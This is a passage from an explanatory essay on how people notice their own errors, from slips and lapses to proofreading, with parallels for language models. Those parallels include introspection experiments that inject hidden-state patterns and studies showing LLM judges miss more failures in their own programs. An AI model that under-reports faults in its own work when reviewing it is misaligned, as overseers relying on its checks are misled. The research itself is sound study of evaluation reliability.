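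Routine checks revealed slightly less than half of the lapses, more than any other method. For slips and mistakes combined, routine checks revealed 17 errors, and outcomes other than the aircraft's behaviour revealed another 17. For example, a pilot who meant to change the frequency on a spare radio channel changed the active one instead, and the crew noticed when the channel went quiet.

Lapses may depend more on routine checks because a pilot who forgets to do something has no action to monitor and may not be watching for a result. But the numbers were small, and the differences between slips, lapses and mistakes were not statistically significant.

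Alexander found a clearer difference when she divided the errors by how familiar the situation was. Pilots themselves noticed 12 of the 24 errors they made while working out a solution to an unfamiliar problem, but only 3 of the 29 they made by misapplying a familiar rule. Alexander suggests that pilots feel less certain when they improvise than when they apply a familiar rule, so they have more reason to look for evidence that their solution has worked.

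Sometimes even a careful check can't reveal an error. If a pilot mishears her assigned altitude, her instruments will show that she is flying where she thinks she should be. The controller can notice the error because he knows both the altitude he assigned and where the aircraft is.

### Remembering what one meant to do

Someone who forgets to buy bread may leave the shop without noticing anything unusual, then remember the bread halfway home. Blavier and colleagues explain this kind of detection with research on prospective memory, the memory for things one intends to do.

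Ellis's model divides an intended action into five phases. Suppose someone borrows a library book. She forms the intention to return it on Monday, keeps it in memory during the week, recalls it on Monday, returns the book, and evaluates whether she has done what she intended. If she first recalls the intention on Tuesday, she realises that she has missed the day, but the same act of remembering would have prevented the lapse if it had come earlier.

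Intentions can come to mind with or without an outside cue. Passing a bank may remind someone to pay a bill, or to call her brother, who is a banker. In a week-long study by Sellen and others, people used an electronic badge to signal whenever they remembered a task the experimenters had given them. They remembered more often in response to cues from their surroundings than spontaneously or through deliberate recall.

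People can notice a lapse this way only if the intention is still active. Some experiments that Blavier and colleagues review suggest that intentions are especially easy to recall before people act on them, and that completing the action suppresses them. But an intention may persist until a person feels that she has finished, whether or not she has. This can help her notice an error, as when someone keeps thinking about a letter and realises that she never completed it. But someone who wrongly believes that she has taken her medicine has no unfinished intention to remind her.

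People who are unsure whether they have done something tend to look at the result instead of searching their memory. Someone who can't remember whether she put sugar in her coffee can taste it. Lapses are therefore easier to confirm when the action would have left a trace.

Blavier and colleagues present their account as a preliminary model, pieced together from separate research on memory and error. Saward studied the phenomenon directly among British naval aircraft engineers, who kept diaries of the times they realised after a job that they had made an error, such as leaving a tool in an engine bay or forgetting to replace an oil cap. They seemed to recall errors best when they deliberately reviewed the job within two hours of the error and in the same surroundings, but some remembered an error at home or while driving. Saward also tested several ways of prompting engineers to find their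 errors, and the most effective was a routine of stopping, looking and listening.

### The cues available to a language model

A model that writes and reviews text without tools has few of these cues. The table compares it with a model that can run code or tests, and with one that receives a user's reply.

| How people notice | Text alone | Code or tests | A user's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
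| From the action | Partly: the model processes what it has written and can add a correction | Partly, as with text alone | Partly: it can review its earlier answer |
| From the outcome | Only from results it works out in the text | Yes: program output and test results | Yes, if the user reports what happened |
| From a limiting function | Almost never: a false sentence doesn't stop the next one | Yes: error messages and rejected commands | Only if the user reports being unable to continue |
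| From another person | No | No, unless the tool brings in another checker | Yes |
| By remembering the intention | Partly: it can refer back to the request while it is still writing | Partly: each result gives it another occasion to do so | Partly: the reply gives it another occasion to do so |

A model's closest equivalent to action-based detection is being able to react to an unlikely token it has just written. As with the cook's tablespoon of salt, this is less likely to help if the model rated the wrong token as the best choice.

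A model working only with text can also detect that one of its own results is impossible, such as a probability of 1.3. This resembles outcome-based detection, but the result comes from the model's own calculations. If the model writes a program without running it, it can only predict what the program will do.

Tools make up for some of this. Suppose a model writes a program to count the shop's pens, which come in 6 boxes of 17 plus 40 loose ones. If the model misspells a variable name, the program may stop with an error message, which works as a limiting function. If the model types 71 instead of 17, the program runs but returns 466. A test that checks for 142 will fail, which reveals the error through its outcome.

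The test works only if the expected answer is right. If the model misreads the number of boxes as 7, it may write both a program that returns 159 and a test that expects 159, and the test will pass. A test written by someone else could catch this error, and so could a trustworthy outside reference such as the chemical databases that Polat and colleagues used.

Users' replies vary in how much they help. A user might describe an outcome ("the program crashes when I open a file") or say where the error is ("the second step is wrong"). "Are you sure?" adds very little, since a user might ask that about a correct answer too.

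In an ordinary chat, a model also can't realize between turns that it forgot something, the way a person might remember the bread on the way home. If a user asks for a report with a summary and the model leaves out the summary, the request is still in the conversation, so the model doesn't need to have kept it in memory as a person would. But once the model ends its turn, it processes nothing more until new input arrives.

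## Comparing the result with what was intended

Only the writer who typed "casual" knows for certain that she meant "causal", so she is in the best position to catch the slip, as long as she compares what she typed with what she meant. Knowing what she meant doesn't help her catch a mistake, and it can keep her from noticing that her writing is unclear.

### Comparing at the right level

According to Norman, people can detect a slip only if they have a way of comparing what they expected with what happened, and the two differ. This comparison is difficult because an intention and an action must be equally specific to be compared. Suppose a driver who intends to go home turns the steering wheel to the right by moving her right hand down and her left hand up. She can't tell from the intention "drive home" alone whether that movement is correct.

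Norman's solution is that people break an intention into smaller ones and check each separately. Going home includes taking a certain road, which includes turning right at a certain corner, which includes moving the hands in a certain way. A speaker might likewise separately check loudness, rhythm, pronunciation, word choice and meaning.

An error can get past a check that works at the wrong level. In one of Norman's examples, a van driver wanted a passenger to adjust the passenger-side mirror but asked him to adjust the window. The passenger didn't understand, and the driver repeated the mistaken request several times. Norman suggests that the driver was only checking whether the word came out properly, and "window" did. This explanation is a guess, since a collection of slips can show that someone missed an error but not which check failed.

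### Levelt's monitor

*Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983) described in more detail how a speaker could make this comparison. Suppose she wants to say that a line leads to a blue dot, but says "red".

1. She forms a message, the idea that the line leads to a blue dot.
2. She finds the words, arranges them in a sentence and prepares their sounds. Levelt treats the result as inner speech. In this example, she picks the wrong colour word here.
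3. She says the sentence aloud.
4. She processes her own sentence with the same system she uses to understand other people. She can do this with inner speech as well as with what she says aloud. The system returns the meaning "the line leads to a red dot".
5. The monitor compares this meaning with the original message. It also checks the sentence against general standards, such as grammar and loudness.
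6. If the mismatch is large enough, the monitor sends an alarm to working memory. The speaker becomes aware of the problem, and can stop and correct herself.

In this account, a speaker has no access to the steps by which she finds and arranges words. She knows only what she wanted to say and what came out. She listens to herself much as she would listen to someone else, except that she knows what she meant to say.

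Levelt preferred this account partly because it doesn't require a second system for checking speech, but he considered the evidence incomplete. Some researchers instead attribute error detection to competition between candidate words while the speaker is still preparing the sentence. *Halting in single word production* tested Levelt's account by having people name pictures and sometimes try to stop when they heard or saw a different word. How well they could stop depended on how similar the word sounded to the picture's name, so the comparison may involve sound as well as meaning.

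Levelt's own evidence came from 53 Dutch speakers who each described 53 patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. They corrected themselves 959 times in 2,809 descriptions. Since Levelt had the patterns, he could also count the wrong colour names that speakers left uncorrected, which is impossible in a diary study. Speakers corrected 218 of the 472 wrong colour names, or 46 percent.

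Speakers corrected 57 percent of the wrong colour names at the end of a phrase, but only about 15 percent of those furthest from the end. Levelt concludes that people pay more attention to their own speech as they finish a phrase. Speakers can therefore miss a slip even when they know what they meant to say and the slip directly contradicts it.

The 46 percent may understate how well people catch slips. Levelt points out that one can't always tell whether a speaker chose the wrong word or misperceived the dot. Pink and orange were among the colours that speakers confused most. A speaker who mistook a pink dot for an orange one and called it orange would have said what she meant, so comparing her words with her intended message could not have revealed the error.

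Norman makes the same point about intentions in general. This kind of monitoring can't detect an error in the intention itself. The physician who believed that 5 milligrams was the right dose, for example, would find that she had written what she meant. The prescription may still conflict with her broader intention to treat the patient safely, but she needs outside information to discover that.

### Meaning that never reached the page

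An author can think her writing conveys what she intended when it doesn't. Take the sentence "Angela killed the man with the gun". An author who means that Angela had the gun will probably read it that way when she checks it. In Levelt's terms, the meaning she gets from the sentence matches her original message, so she detects no error. A reader who doesn't know what she meant may conclude that the man had the gun.

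*Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002) used sentences like this to test whether speakers know how well they get their meaning across. Forty pairs of people took part, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. In each pair, the speaker read out 16 ambiguous sentences, trying to convey a particular meaning for each, and the listener had to work out which meaning the speaker intended. After each sentence, the speaker turned away, so that the listener's face wouldn't provide any clues, and estimated whether the listener had understood.

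Speakers thought that listeners had understood 72 percent of the time, but the true figure was 61 percent. Read the Sequences' *Illusion of Transparency* gives the two kinds of error behind this difference. Speakers missed 46 percent of their failures, thinking that listeners had understood when they hadn't, but raised false alarms for only 12 percent of their successes. These rates imply that about a quarter of the sentences that speakers thought were understood were not.

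The speakers knew that every sentence was ambiguous, which should have made them more cautious than people are in ordinary conversation. But they didn't write the sentences themselves, and people may avoid some of these ambiguities when they choose their own words.

The speakers' knowledge of what they meant doesn't seem to be enough to explain their overestimates. In a second part of the study, another 37 people learned the intended meanings, listened to recordings of the speakers, and estimated how often the listeners had understood. They knew what the speakers meant, yet their estimate was 56 percent, slightly below the true figure. Keysar suggested that the effort of speaking leaves less for judging the result, and that speakers rely too much on the pauses and stresses they use to make their meaning clear.

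In other experiments, knowing the intention was enough to mislead people who hadn't said anything themselves. Read the Sequences describes one by Keysar in which a man leaves a friend a phone message praising a restaurant she had recommended. Of the people told that his meal had been bad, 59 percent thought the message was sarcastic and that the friend would realise it. Of those told that it had been good, only 3 percent thought she would hear sarcasm. The message was the same in both cases, and the friend didn't know how the meal had been. Knowing the intention doesn't always distort people's judgement, though, and producing the words seems to add a bias of its own.

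The problem also occurs when people choose their own words and have good reason to be clear. In a study from the University of Chicago's *All research* collection, departing hospital interns told incoming ones about their patients. For 60 percent of the patients, the incoming intern didn't recognise the information that the departing intern considered most important, though both thought the handoff had gone well.

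One way to test this in writing is to compare how well people revise their own texts and other people's, as Elsa Bartlett did with schoolchildren in research published in 1982. The children found problems more easily in other people's texts. In their own, they had particular trouble with unclear references, such as a "he" that could mean either of two boys. The child who wrote the story knows which boy she means, so the ambiguity is harder for her to see, but this knowledge doesn't affect whether she notices a missing verb.

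*Children's Revision of Textual Flaws* (2010) found a smaller difference. Fifth-graders wrote a story for a class anthology, then revised both their own errors and errors the experimenters had planted. They corrected their own errors somewhat less often, but still corrected a fairly large share. The difference appeared for surface errors as well as errors of meaning. Knowing the intended meaning doesn't obviously explain why a child would miss her own spelling errors. She may see the letters she expects instead of the ones that are there, or she may not know the correct spelling. The planted errors also differed from the children's own and may have been easier to correct.

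Speakers can notice ambiguity in their own words. Levelt counted 46 corrections that seemed meant to remove it. For example, one speaker said "in the middle" and then added "of the paper", because the listener might have thought of the middle of the pattern. These made up 5 percent of all corrections, while corrections of wrong words made up 38 percent. But Levelt didn't count the ambiguities that speakers left in place, so the difference could just mean that ambiguities were rarer than wrong words.

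### What could count as an intention in a model

A language model has no intention in the way a writer does, but the user's request could play a similar role, and so could a plan that the model writes out before it answers. Both are text, so a second model or a person can check the work against them just as well as the model itself can. This is why it matters whether a reviewer sees the original instructions.

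The third candidate is the hidden states and probabilities that the model computes before each token, which amount to a record of what it was about to write. This record is closer to the private knowledge of the writer who typed "casual". The text doesn't show it, but the model can still use the hidden states from earlier positions while it processes later ones. In principle, it could compare what it was about to write with what appeared in the text.

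### Making a model accept a word it didn't choose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's language models make this comparison. A user gave the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word it thought about when reading it. Lindsey replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread". The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied that it was an accident.

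That reply doesn't prove that the model consulted a record of what it had been about to write. It could have reread the sentence and concluded that "bread" was an odd answer, as any reader could. To distinguish between the two explanations, Lindsey altered the record and left the text unchanged.

He first needed a pattern of hidden-state numbers to represent each word. For "bread", he recorded the hidden states of a model about to answer the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He added this pattern to the model's hidden states while it processed the sentence about the clock, before the word "bread" appeared in its turn. If the model relied on its earlier hidden states, they would now suggest that it had already been thinking of bread.

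Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply claimed the word as intended or disowned it. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.1.

| Pattern added | Where | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nowhere | The model usually disowned the word |
| The word in its turn | The sentence, before the word appeared | It disowned the word less often |
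| A random other word | The sentence, before the word appeared | It disowned the word more often than with the matching pattern |
| The word in its turn | The user's question, after the word appeared | No similar drop |

Injecting random patterns tests whether any interference with the hidden states would make the model accept the word. Injecting the "bread" pattern after the prefill tests whether the pattern simply makes the model more willing to defend the word. Neither explanation accounts for the effect. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still repeat the sentence about the clock while the pattern was present, in case the injection had replaced it with something about bread.

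When the model accepted a word, it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. In one example, Opus 4.1 claimed it had meant to say "bread", tried to explain the connection, and then backed away from its explanation. Lindsey didn't count this as disowning the word, because the model had first accepted it.

Claude Opus 4.1 and its predecessor, Opus 4, showed the largest effects of the models tested, which went back to the Claude 3 generation, and many of the others showed smaller effects. For each model, Lindsey reports the largest drop across all the injection strengths and layers (the successive stages through which a model processes text) that he tried. With so many combinations, chance alone could produce a small drop, so the smaller effects are less convincing. Lindsey also warns that the models differ in too many ways to say what caused the differences in their results.

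His other warnings apply to Opus 4.1 as well. He used only one or a few wordings of each request, and the results may depend on the wording. Injected patterns never occur in training, so the models' behaviour here may not reflect how they normally behave. A pattern meant to represent bread may also carry other meanings. He describes the abilities studied across the paper as highly unreliable.

The experiment also doesn't settle what information the model uses. Lindsey suggests that part of the network compares the word in the model's turn with its earlier prediction. But adding the pattern for bread also changes how the model represents the sentence itself. If the model used those altered hidden states to recompute what it would have said, it might also arrive at "bread". The result is therefore good evidence that earlier hidden states influence the answer, but weaker evidence that the model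 stores a particular word as its intention and looks it up. Lindsey treats recomputing the word and looking up a stored one as two ends of a range, and doesn't claim to know where the models fall.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, raise a related doubt about how much information a model can get from its hidden states. They repeated another of Lindsey's experiments on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In this experiment, the user tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" and asks whether it detects one. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 percent of the trials with a coherent answer, but it named the right concept in at most 14 percent at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

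Some of those reports may reflect a general tendency to say yes. At one injection setting, Qwen also claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts even more often at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do detect something but mostly cannot identify it. Such a signal would let a model detect that something was wrong without supplying the correction, like the vague feeling of the man who was told that his scissors were a hair comb. Lindsey's prefill experiment suggests more specific detection, because the model's acceptance of "bread" depended on whether the injected pattern matched the word.

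### A wrong token at 5 percent and at 95 percent

Lindsey tested models on random words that someone else had chosen, not on their own errors. To apply his result to those errors, we have to reason from how models produce text. The probabilities below are invented.

Suppose a model adding up the shop's pens writes 112 instead of 102. If the error is like a slip, the model gave 102 a probability of 90 percent and 112 only 5 percent. If it is like a mistake, the model gave 112 a probability of 95 percent and 102 only 3 percent.

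One can measure how surprising a token is to the model by taking the natural logarithm of its probability and reversing the sign:

surprise = −ln p

A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is based on the average surprise over a whole text. A token with a probability of 5 percent has a surprise of 3.0, compared with 0.05 for a token at 95 percent. However, surprise alone is a poor sign of error. If a story introduces a new character and the model gives each of 20 names a probability of 5 percent, any name it writes will have a surprise of 3.0, even though none of them would be wrong.

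A better test compares a token's surprise with the surprise expected at that point, which is the average surprise of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The table assumes that any remaining probability in the two sums belongs to one other number.

| What the model writes | Surprise | Expected surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 112, when it favoured 102 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 112, when it favoured 112 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
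| One of 20 equally likely names | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Only the slip stands out. The mistake is even less surprising than the average token at that point, so a check based on the model's own expectations would pass it more readily than a typical correct answer. Many real errors fall between these two cases. If the model gave 112 a probability of 40 percent and 102 a probability of 35 percent, the wrong answer would be its first choice, but the close second would indicate uncertainty.

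There is good reason to think that results for prefills apply to slips like the first one. After "6 × 17 =", a model processes the token 112 in the same way whether the random draw picked it or an experimenter put it there, and the hidden states before the token are the same too. But the probability of a random word like "bread" as a response to a sentence about a clock is probably far below 5 percent, and nobody knows how unlikely a token has to be before a model reacts to it. Lindsey's user also asked outright whether the word was an accident, which a model in the middle of a calculation is usually not asked.

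The experiment also doesn't show how often a model would disown a word it had chosen itself (the false-alarm rate), because every word in it was prefilled. A model that apologised whenever a user asked "Did you mean to say that?" would have looked equally good in the trials without an injection.

If the mechanism works on a model's own output, it could catch only errors where the text differs from what the model was much more likely to write, such as a wrong digit in a number it was copying, or a wrong name that it gets right in nearly every other sample. It could also catch words that someone else inserted. It couldn't catch a false date that the model learned in training, a wrong formula that it confidently applied, or a misreading of the question, because there the model writes what it was most likely to write.

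Developers can prevent most slips of this kind more easily by having the software always pick the most likely token. The remaining errors then come from tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, and this comparison is worst at finding those errors.

Even when a slip leaves a trace, the trace appears only at the step where the slip happened. Once the model has written 112, it may give 152 a probability close to 1 as the result of 112 + 40, because that addition is correct even though the final answer is wrong. Checking only the last line would therefore find nothing, while going back to the multiplication might reveal the error.

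A model can also check its answer against the user's request, and this check doesn't depend on token probabilities. If the user asked only for the pens in the boxes and the model added the 40 loose ones, its answer doesn't match the request, even if it gave every token a high probability. The model can find the mistake by rereading the request, unless it misreads the request the same way again.

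## Familiar and fluent text

A writer's knowledge of what she meant doesn't obviously explain why she would miss her own misspellings. The popular explanation is that she knows her text so well that she stops looking closely and reads the word she expects to see.

This explanation mixes familiarity, which is how well a reader already knows a particular text, with fluency, which is how easily she reads it. Rereading usually increases both, but a text she has never seen can also be fluent if its words are common and easy to predict.

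### How expectation could hide an error

A reader's eyes jump from one point in a line to the next and take in words during the pauses, called fixations. Readers don't fixate on every word. In *What impacts success in proofreading?*, Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) review evidence that readers are more likely to skim or skip common words, and that they spend less time on words they can predict from what came before. Readers may therefore look only briefly at an error in such a word, or not at all.

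The review also lists errors that are especially hard to find, such as "to" in place of "too". But Mouthaan and Vitello found few studies of proofreading, so they relied heavily on research into ordinary reading.

A reader might also look straight at an error and misread it. On one account, she combines what she sees with what the writer is likely to have written, and settles on the most probable reading:

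odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

In the sentence "The best part of student like is socializing", the context might make "life" 1,000 times as likely as "like" (the numbers here are invented). If the visual evidence from a quick glance favours "like" by 50 to 1, the odds are still 20 to 1 that the word is "life", so the reader misses the error. She would see it after a longer look that favoured "like" by 10,000 to 1, because the odds would then be 10 to 1 that the word is "like".

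Familiarity could make the error harder to see by strengthening the writer's expectation. If she remembers choosing "life", her odds before looking might be 100,000 to 1 in favor of "life", and even the longer look would only reduce them to 10 to 1.

But familiarity could also help. Someone who already knows what a passage says doesn't have to work out its meaning, so she can give more attention to the letters. She also knows which word belongs in each place and can compare it with the print. The theory alone can't predict which effect is stronger.

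People also read differently when they are looking for errors. *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability* (2014) compares eye movements in ordinary reading and proofreading, and finds that readers adjust how they respond to common and predictable words. Someone who skips such words in a novel may not skip them in a draft she is checking. In a separate proofreading experiment, people were less accurate on common words and in sentences that made a word easy to predict, which fits the popular explanation. But they were also slower there, which would be surprising if they were skipping the words.

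### Rereading someone else's text

In the first experiments on familiarity, people proofread texts they hadn't written, and familiarity helped. In *Proofreading familiar text* (Levy, 1983), people found visual errors more easily in a passage they already knew something about than in an unfamiliar one. A year later, Levy and Begin removed a possible flaw in the design and got the same result, with people finding errors faster and more accurately in familiar texts.

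Levy and Begin's explanation is that a familiar passage takes less work to understand, which leaves the reader more capacity for finding errors. In their third experiment, they found no sign that readers of familiar text neglected either its letters or its meaning.

The five experiments in *Processing changes across reading encounters* (1986) extended the result to wrong words that violated grammar or meaning. Familiarity made these errors easier to detect too, and people kept detecting them well over several readings. Readers also sped up even when the typescript changed between readings, so they weren't just getting used to the look of the page.

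In *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead used different misspellings on each reading, so people could not do better by remembering where the errors were. Over four or five readings, people read faster, and the share of misspellings they crossed out stayed the same or rose. Levy, Nicholls and Kohen used the same method with good and poor readers in several school grades. Both groups read faster and found more errors on later readings.

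That last result suggests that the children read the print thoroughly and became more efficient at it. It contradicts one version of the popular explanation, in which fluent readers sample the print and fill in the rest from memory. If the children had been doing that, they should have missed more of the new misspellings as they got to know the story.

An author may still be a special case, because the person who chose every word of a passage knows it better than someone who has read it four times.

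### Proofreading one's own text

The best-known evidence that writers are worse at checking their own text than other people's comes from two experiments published in 1993. In the first, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they proofread their own essay, another student's essay that was new to them, or another student's essay that they had already seen without errors.

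Students proofread best when they had previewed someone else's essay and worst when the essay was their own. Writers found about 20 percent fewer errors in their own essays than other students found in a familiar essay by someone else. But each condition had only 10 people, so a single careless proofreader could have noticeably changed the result. One person who scored 40 percentage points below the rest would lower the group's average by 4 points.

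In the second experiment, the students waited two weeks before proofreading, and most of the disadvantage disappeared. The researchers concluded that the cause was probably extreme familiarity, and that having written the text didn't matter in itself.

This conclusion has two problems. Two weeks is also long enough for a writer to forget exactly what she meant, so the delay can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of knowing what she meant. And the preview had made people better at finding errors, so familiarity would have to help up to some point and then hurt. Unless someone measures that point, the theory can fit almost any result.

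In a later experiment, from 2005, people read an error-free passage and then either typed it out or wrote an essay using its contents. Both activities made them faster when they later proofread, but only typing made them more accurate. In another experiment in the series, people felt most familiar with sentences they had generated themselves. These results suggest that writing a text makes people faster at proofreading it, but without the gain in accuracy that familiarity usually brings. Writing it doesn't necessarily make them less accurate than they would be with a text they had never seen.

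An experiment published in 2009, however, suggests that errors stand out more in a text one knows well. A computer program inserted errors into small grammatical words in two passages, one written by the proofreader and one by someone else. Each error was itself a real word, so a spelling checker would have had trouble catching it. Changes to the typescript that made people's own writing less familiar could also make the inserted errors less noticeable, even though proofreaders are often told to change the font so that their text looks new.

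In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012) asked 36 people to write an essay and then search for a particular letter in it and in someone else's essay. In both essays, they missed the letter more often in common short words such as "the" than in other words, as readers generally do. But they missed it less often overall in their own essay. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that writers barely look at their own words, although finding a letter is a simpler task than recognising that a word is wrong.

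Burgoyne and colleagues studied the question again in 2022, tracking people's eye movements as they proofread. Their second experiment added a study period intended to make the writers' own text extremely familiar.

| | Errors found in own text | Errors found in another's text | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 88.6% | 83.3% | .059 |
| Second experiment, after study | 82.8% | 88.8% | .051 |

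The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. Both results just miss the usual cutoff for statistical significance, p below .05, and they point in opposite directions. Writers might be better at checking their own text until they know it too well, which would fit the conclusion from 1993, or neither difference may be real.

In the first experiment, people made fewer fixations on their own text but didn't find fewer errors in it, so people can look at a text less and still check it as well. Writers do seem to read their own words in an unusual way, though. Readers usually look longer at rarer words, but when other researchers tracked people's eyes during composition, they didn't find this effect.

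It is therefore unclear whether people are worse at finding typing errors in their own text than in other people's. They did worse on their own text in small experiments under particular conditions, but did better in several other comparisons.

None of these proofreading studies settles how well writers find their own errors, because the studies used inserted typing errors. A writer who never typed the inserted error "student like" can compare the page with a correct version in memory, but a writer who believes that "definately" is correct will remember the misspelling. Typists also notice many of their slips as they make them, so the errors left in a finished draft are ones the writer has already missed at least once. These may be harder for her to find than errors a computer has just added.

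### Perplexity as a counterpart to fluency

For a language model, the nearest counterpart to fluency is low perplexity, or high predictability, which is typical of the model's own output. People supposedly overlook errors in predictable text, but predictability can't affect a model in quite the same way.

A standard language model processes every token and receives each one exactly, so it doesn't skip words as a human reader can. A reader who expects "life" may see "life" where the page has "like", because a glance gives uncertain evidence about the letters. A model that predicts "life" receives the token for "like", and the stronger its prediction, the lower the probability it gave that token. The model may still interpret the sentence as if the word were "life", just as it can answer a question full of typing errors, but the token's low probability is a signal of the error. This signal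 is missing only when the model predicted the error itself.

Perplexity also describes a whole text, while an error may occupy a single token. Suppose a 300-token answer has a perplexity of 3, and someone replaces one typical token with a wrong one that the model gave a probability of 1 in 10,000. The new token's surprise is 9.2, while the average was 1.1. If the other probabilities stay the same, the average rises by about 0.03 and the perplexity to 3.08. The answer as a whole is almost as fluent as before, although the error is extremely surprising where it occurs.

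A language model might rate fluent answers too highly overall, or it might miss an error because the error itself is predictable. Most of the research concerns the first possibility.

### Models that prefer predictable text

Developers often use a language model as a judge, to score answers or choose the better of two. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) examined why such judges tend to favour their own answers. It used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. Eight of those models, all now old, served as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second answer.

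GPT-4 had the strongest bias toward its own answers. Its judgments matched people's in 94.5 percent of cases where people preferred its answer, but in only 42.5 percent of cases where they preferred the other model's.

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to familiarity, since nobody had told them which answers were their own. They used perplexity to measure how much more predictable one answer in each pair was than the other, grouped the pairs by this difference, and compared the judges' choices with people's choices in each group. People also chose the more predictable answer more often, but the tendency was stronger than in people for four of the six judges for which perplexity was available. At the same difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

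Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that self-preference is a preference for familiar text. They couldn't test this for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because its developer doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. The explanation also poorly fits the judge oasst-pythia-12b, which favoured predictable answers more than people did but slightly underrated its own.

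Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether perplexity could explain another bias, towards answers in English. They gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, multiple-choice questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. In some tests, one answer was in English and the other in another language, and most of the judges favoured the English one. Models are usually strongest in English, so the judges could have been favouring predictable text.

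Perplexity explained only part of the judges' preference. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squared, this means that a straight-line relationship with perplexity would account for 9 to 16 percent of the variation. The judge M-Prometheus-14B was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

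Because one answer was always wrong, a preference for English could lead these judges to choose the wrong answer. But a judge can prefer an answer without missing an error in it. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-Turbo gives a list, while GPT-4 first explains that it can't see physical objects. GPT-4 preferred its own answer and people preferred the other, but neither answer contained an error. A judge might also spot an error in a fluent answer and still prefer that answer because the alternative is worse.

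### Missing an error in predictable text

Measuring missed errors requires giving a judge faulty work and asking whether it is wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) come close to this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had 12 models produce answers and then judge their own and one another's answers against lists of specific requirements. For programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, each requirement was a test that the program should pass. Running the program showed whether it passed, so the experimenters could calculate the judge's miss rate (one minus its hit rate), which is the share of failed tests that the judge wrongly marked as passed.

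They then compared the miss rates for a judge's own work and for work by unrelated models:

ratio = miss rate on own work / average miss rate on unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means that the judge misses failures equally often in its own programs and in those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed about 30 percent of the failures in its own programs and an average of 17 percent in the others, a ratio of 1.78.

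If low perplexity were the whole explanation, the ratio should fall to 1 when the judge compares equally predictable texts. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the nine judges with public weights, since they could calculate perplexity for those. For each judge, they ranked all the outputs by predictability and divided them into quarters. The table gives the combined ratio for the most predictable quarter.

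| Task | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| Medical conversations | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| Following precise instructions | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

In programming, judges still missed about one and a half times as many failures in their own work as in other models' work, even though the other models' programs in this quarter were also highly predictable to them. The difference was tiny for medical conversations, where the judges were checked against a majority vote of five models, which is less reliable than running a program. Precise instructions, such as a ban on commas, showed no clear difference.

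The programming result is evidence against perplexity as a complete explanation, but the comparison is rough because a quarter of all the outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own programs may have been more predictable than the others within it. The other quarters contain too few of a judge's own outputs to give useful estimates. In the third quarter for programming, the estimated ratio is 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44. The analysis also leaves out GPT-5, which had by far the highest ratio in programming, for the same reason that the earlier work left out GPT-4.

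Whether the judge recognised its own work was a better predictor. When the nine judges were asked who had written each program, their ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. Authorship may therefore affect a judge's scores separately from fluency, and labels that name an author can also change them.

These ratios compare a judge's own work with other models' work of similar perplexity, so they don't show whether the judge misses more errors as text becomes more predictable. A judge could have a ratio of 1 in every quarter and still miss twice as many errors in the most predictable quarter as in the least predictable one, as long as the increase was the same for its own work and other models' work.

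*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark published in August, measures missed errors without comparing who wrote the text. Models asked to decide whether sentences were grammatically correct performed near chance, and missed real errors more often than they flagged correct sentences. The same models were mostly competent at preserving meaning when they translated well-resourced languages, so they could write a language fluently without being able to judge it reliably.

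*M-GATE* proposes that models miss many of these errors because the errors are common in everyday writing. A model trained on that writing learns them as normal usage, much as someone who constantly sees "would of" may stop noticing that it should be "would have". If so, the errors escape detection because they are predictable. This is still a hypothesis, because the benchmark doesn't compare the perplexity of the errors that models missed with that of the errors they caught.

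A direct test would put the same false step into several versions of a solution, varying only how much probability the model assigns to the wording, and ask the model whether each version contains an error. Correct solutions with the same variation in wording would give the false-alarm rate.

The model would also have to be able to correct the errors when someone points them out. Otherwise, it might miss them because it doesn't know the right answer, however fluent the surrounding text is.

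## Judging one's own work more leniently

A writer might also miss errors because she judges her own work more leniently than other people's. Researchers can test this more fairly by keeping the work the same and changing only whose work it appears to be. Comparing how well she proofreads her own essay and a stranger's wouldn't isolate leniency, because the essays also differ in wording, in familiarity and in the errors they contain.

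### People judging their own arguments as a stranger's

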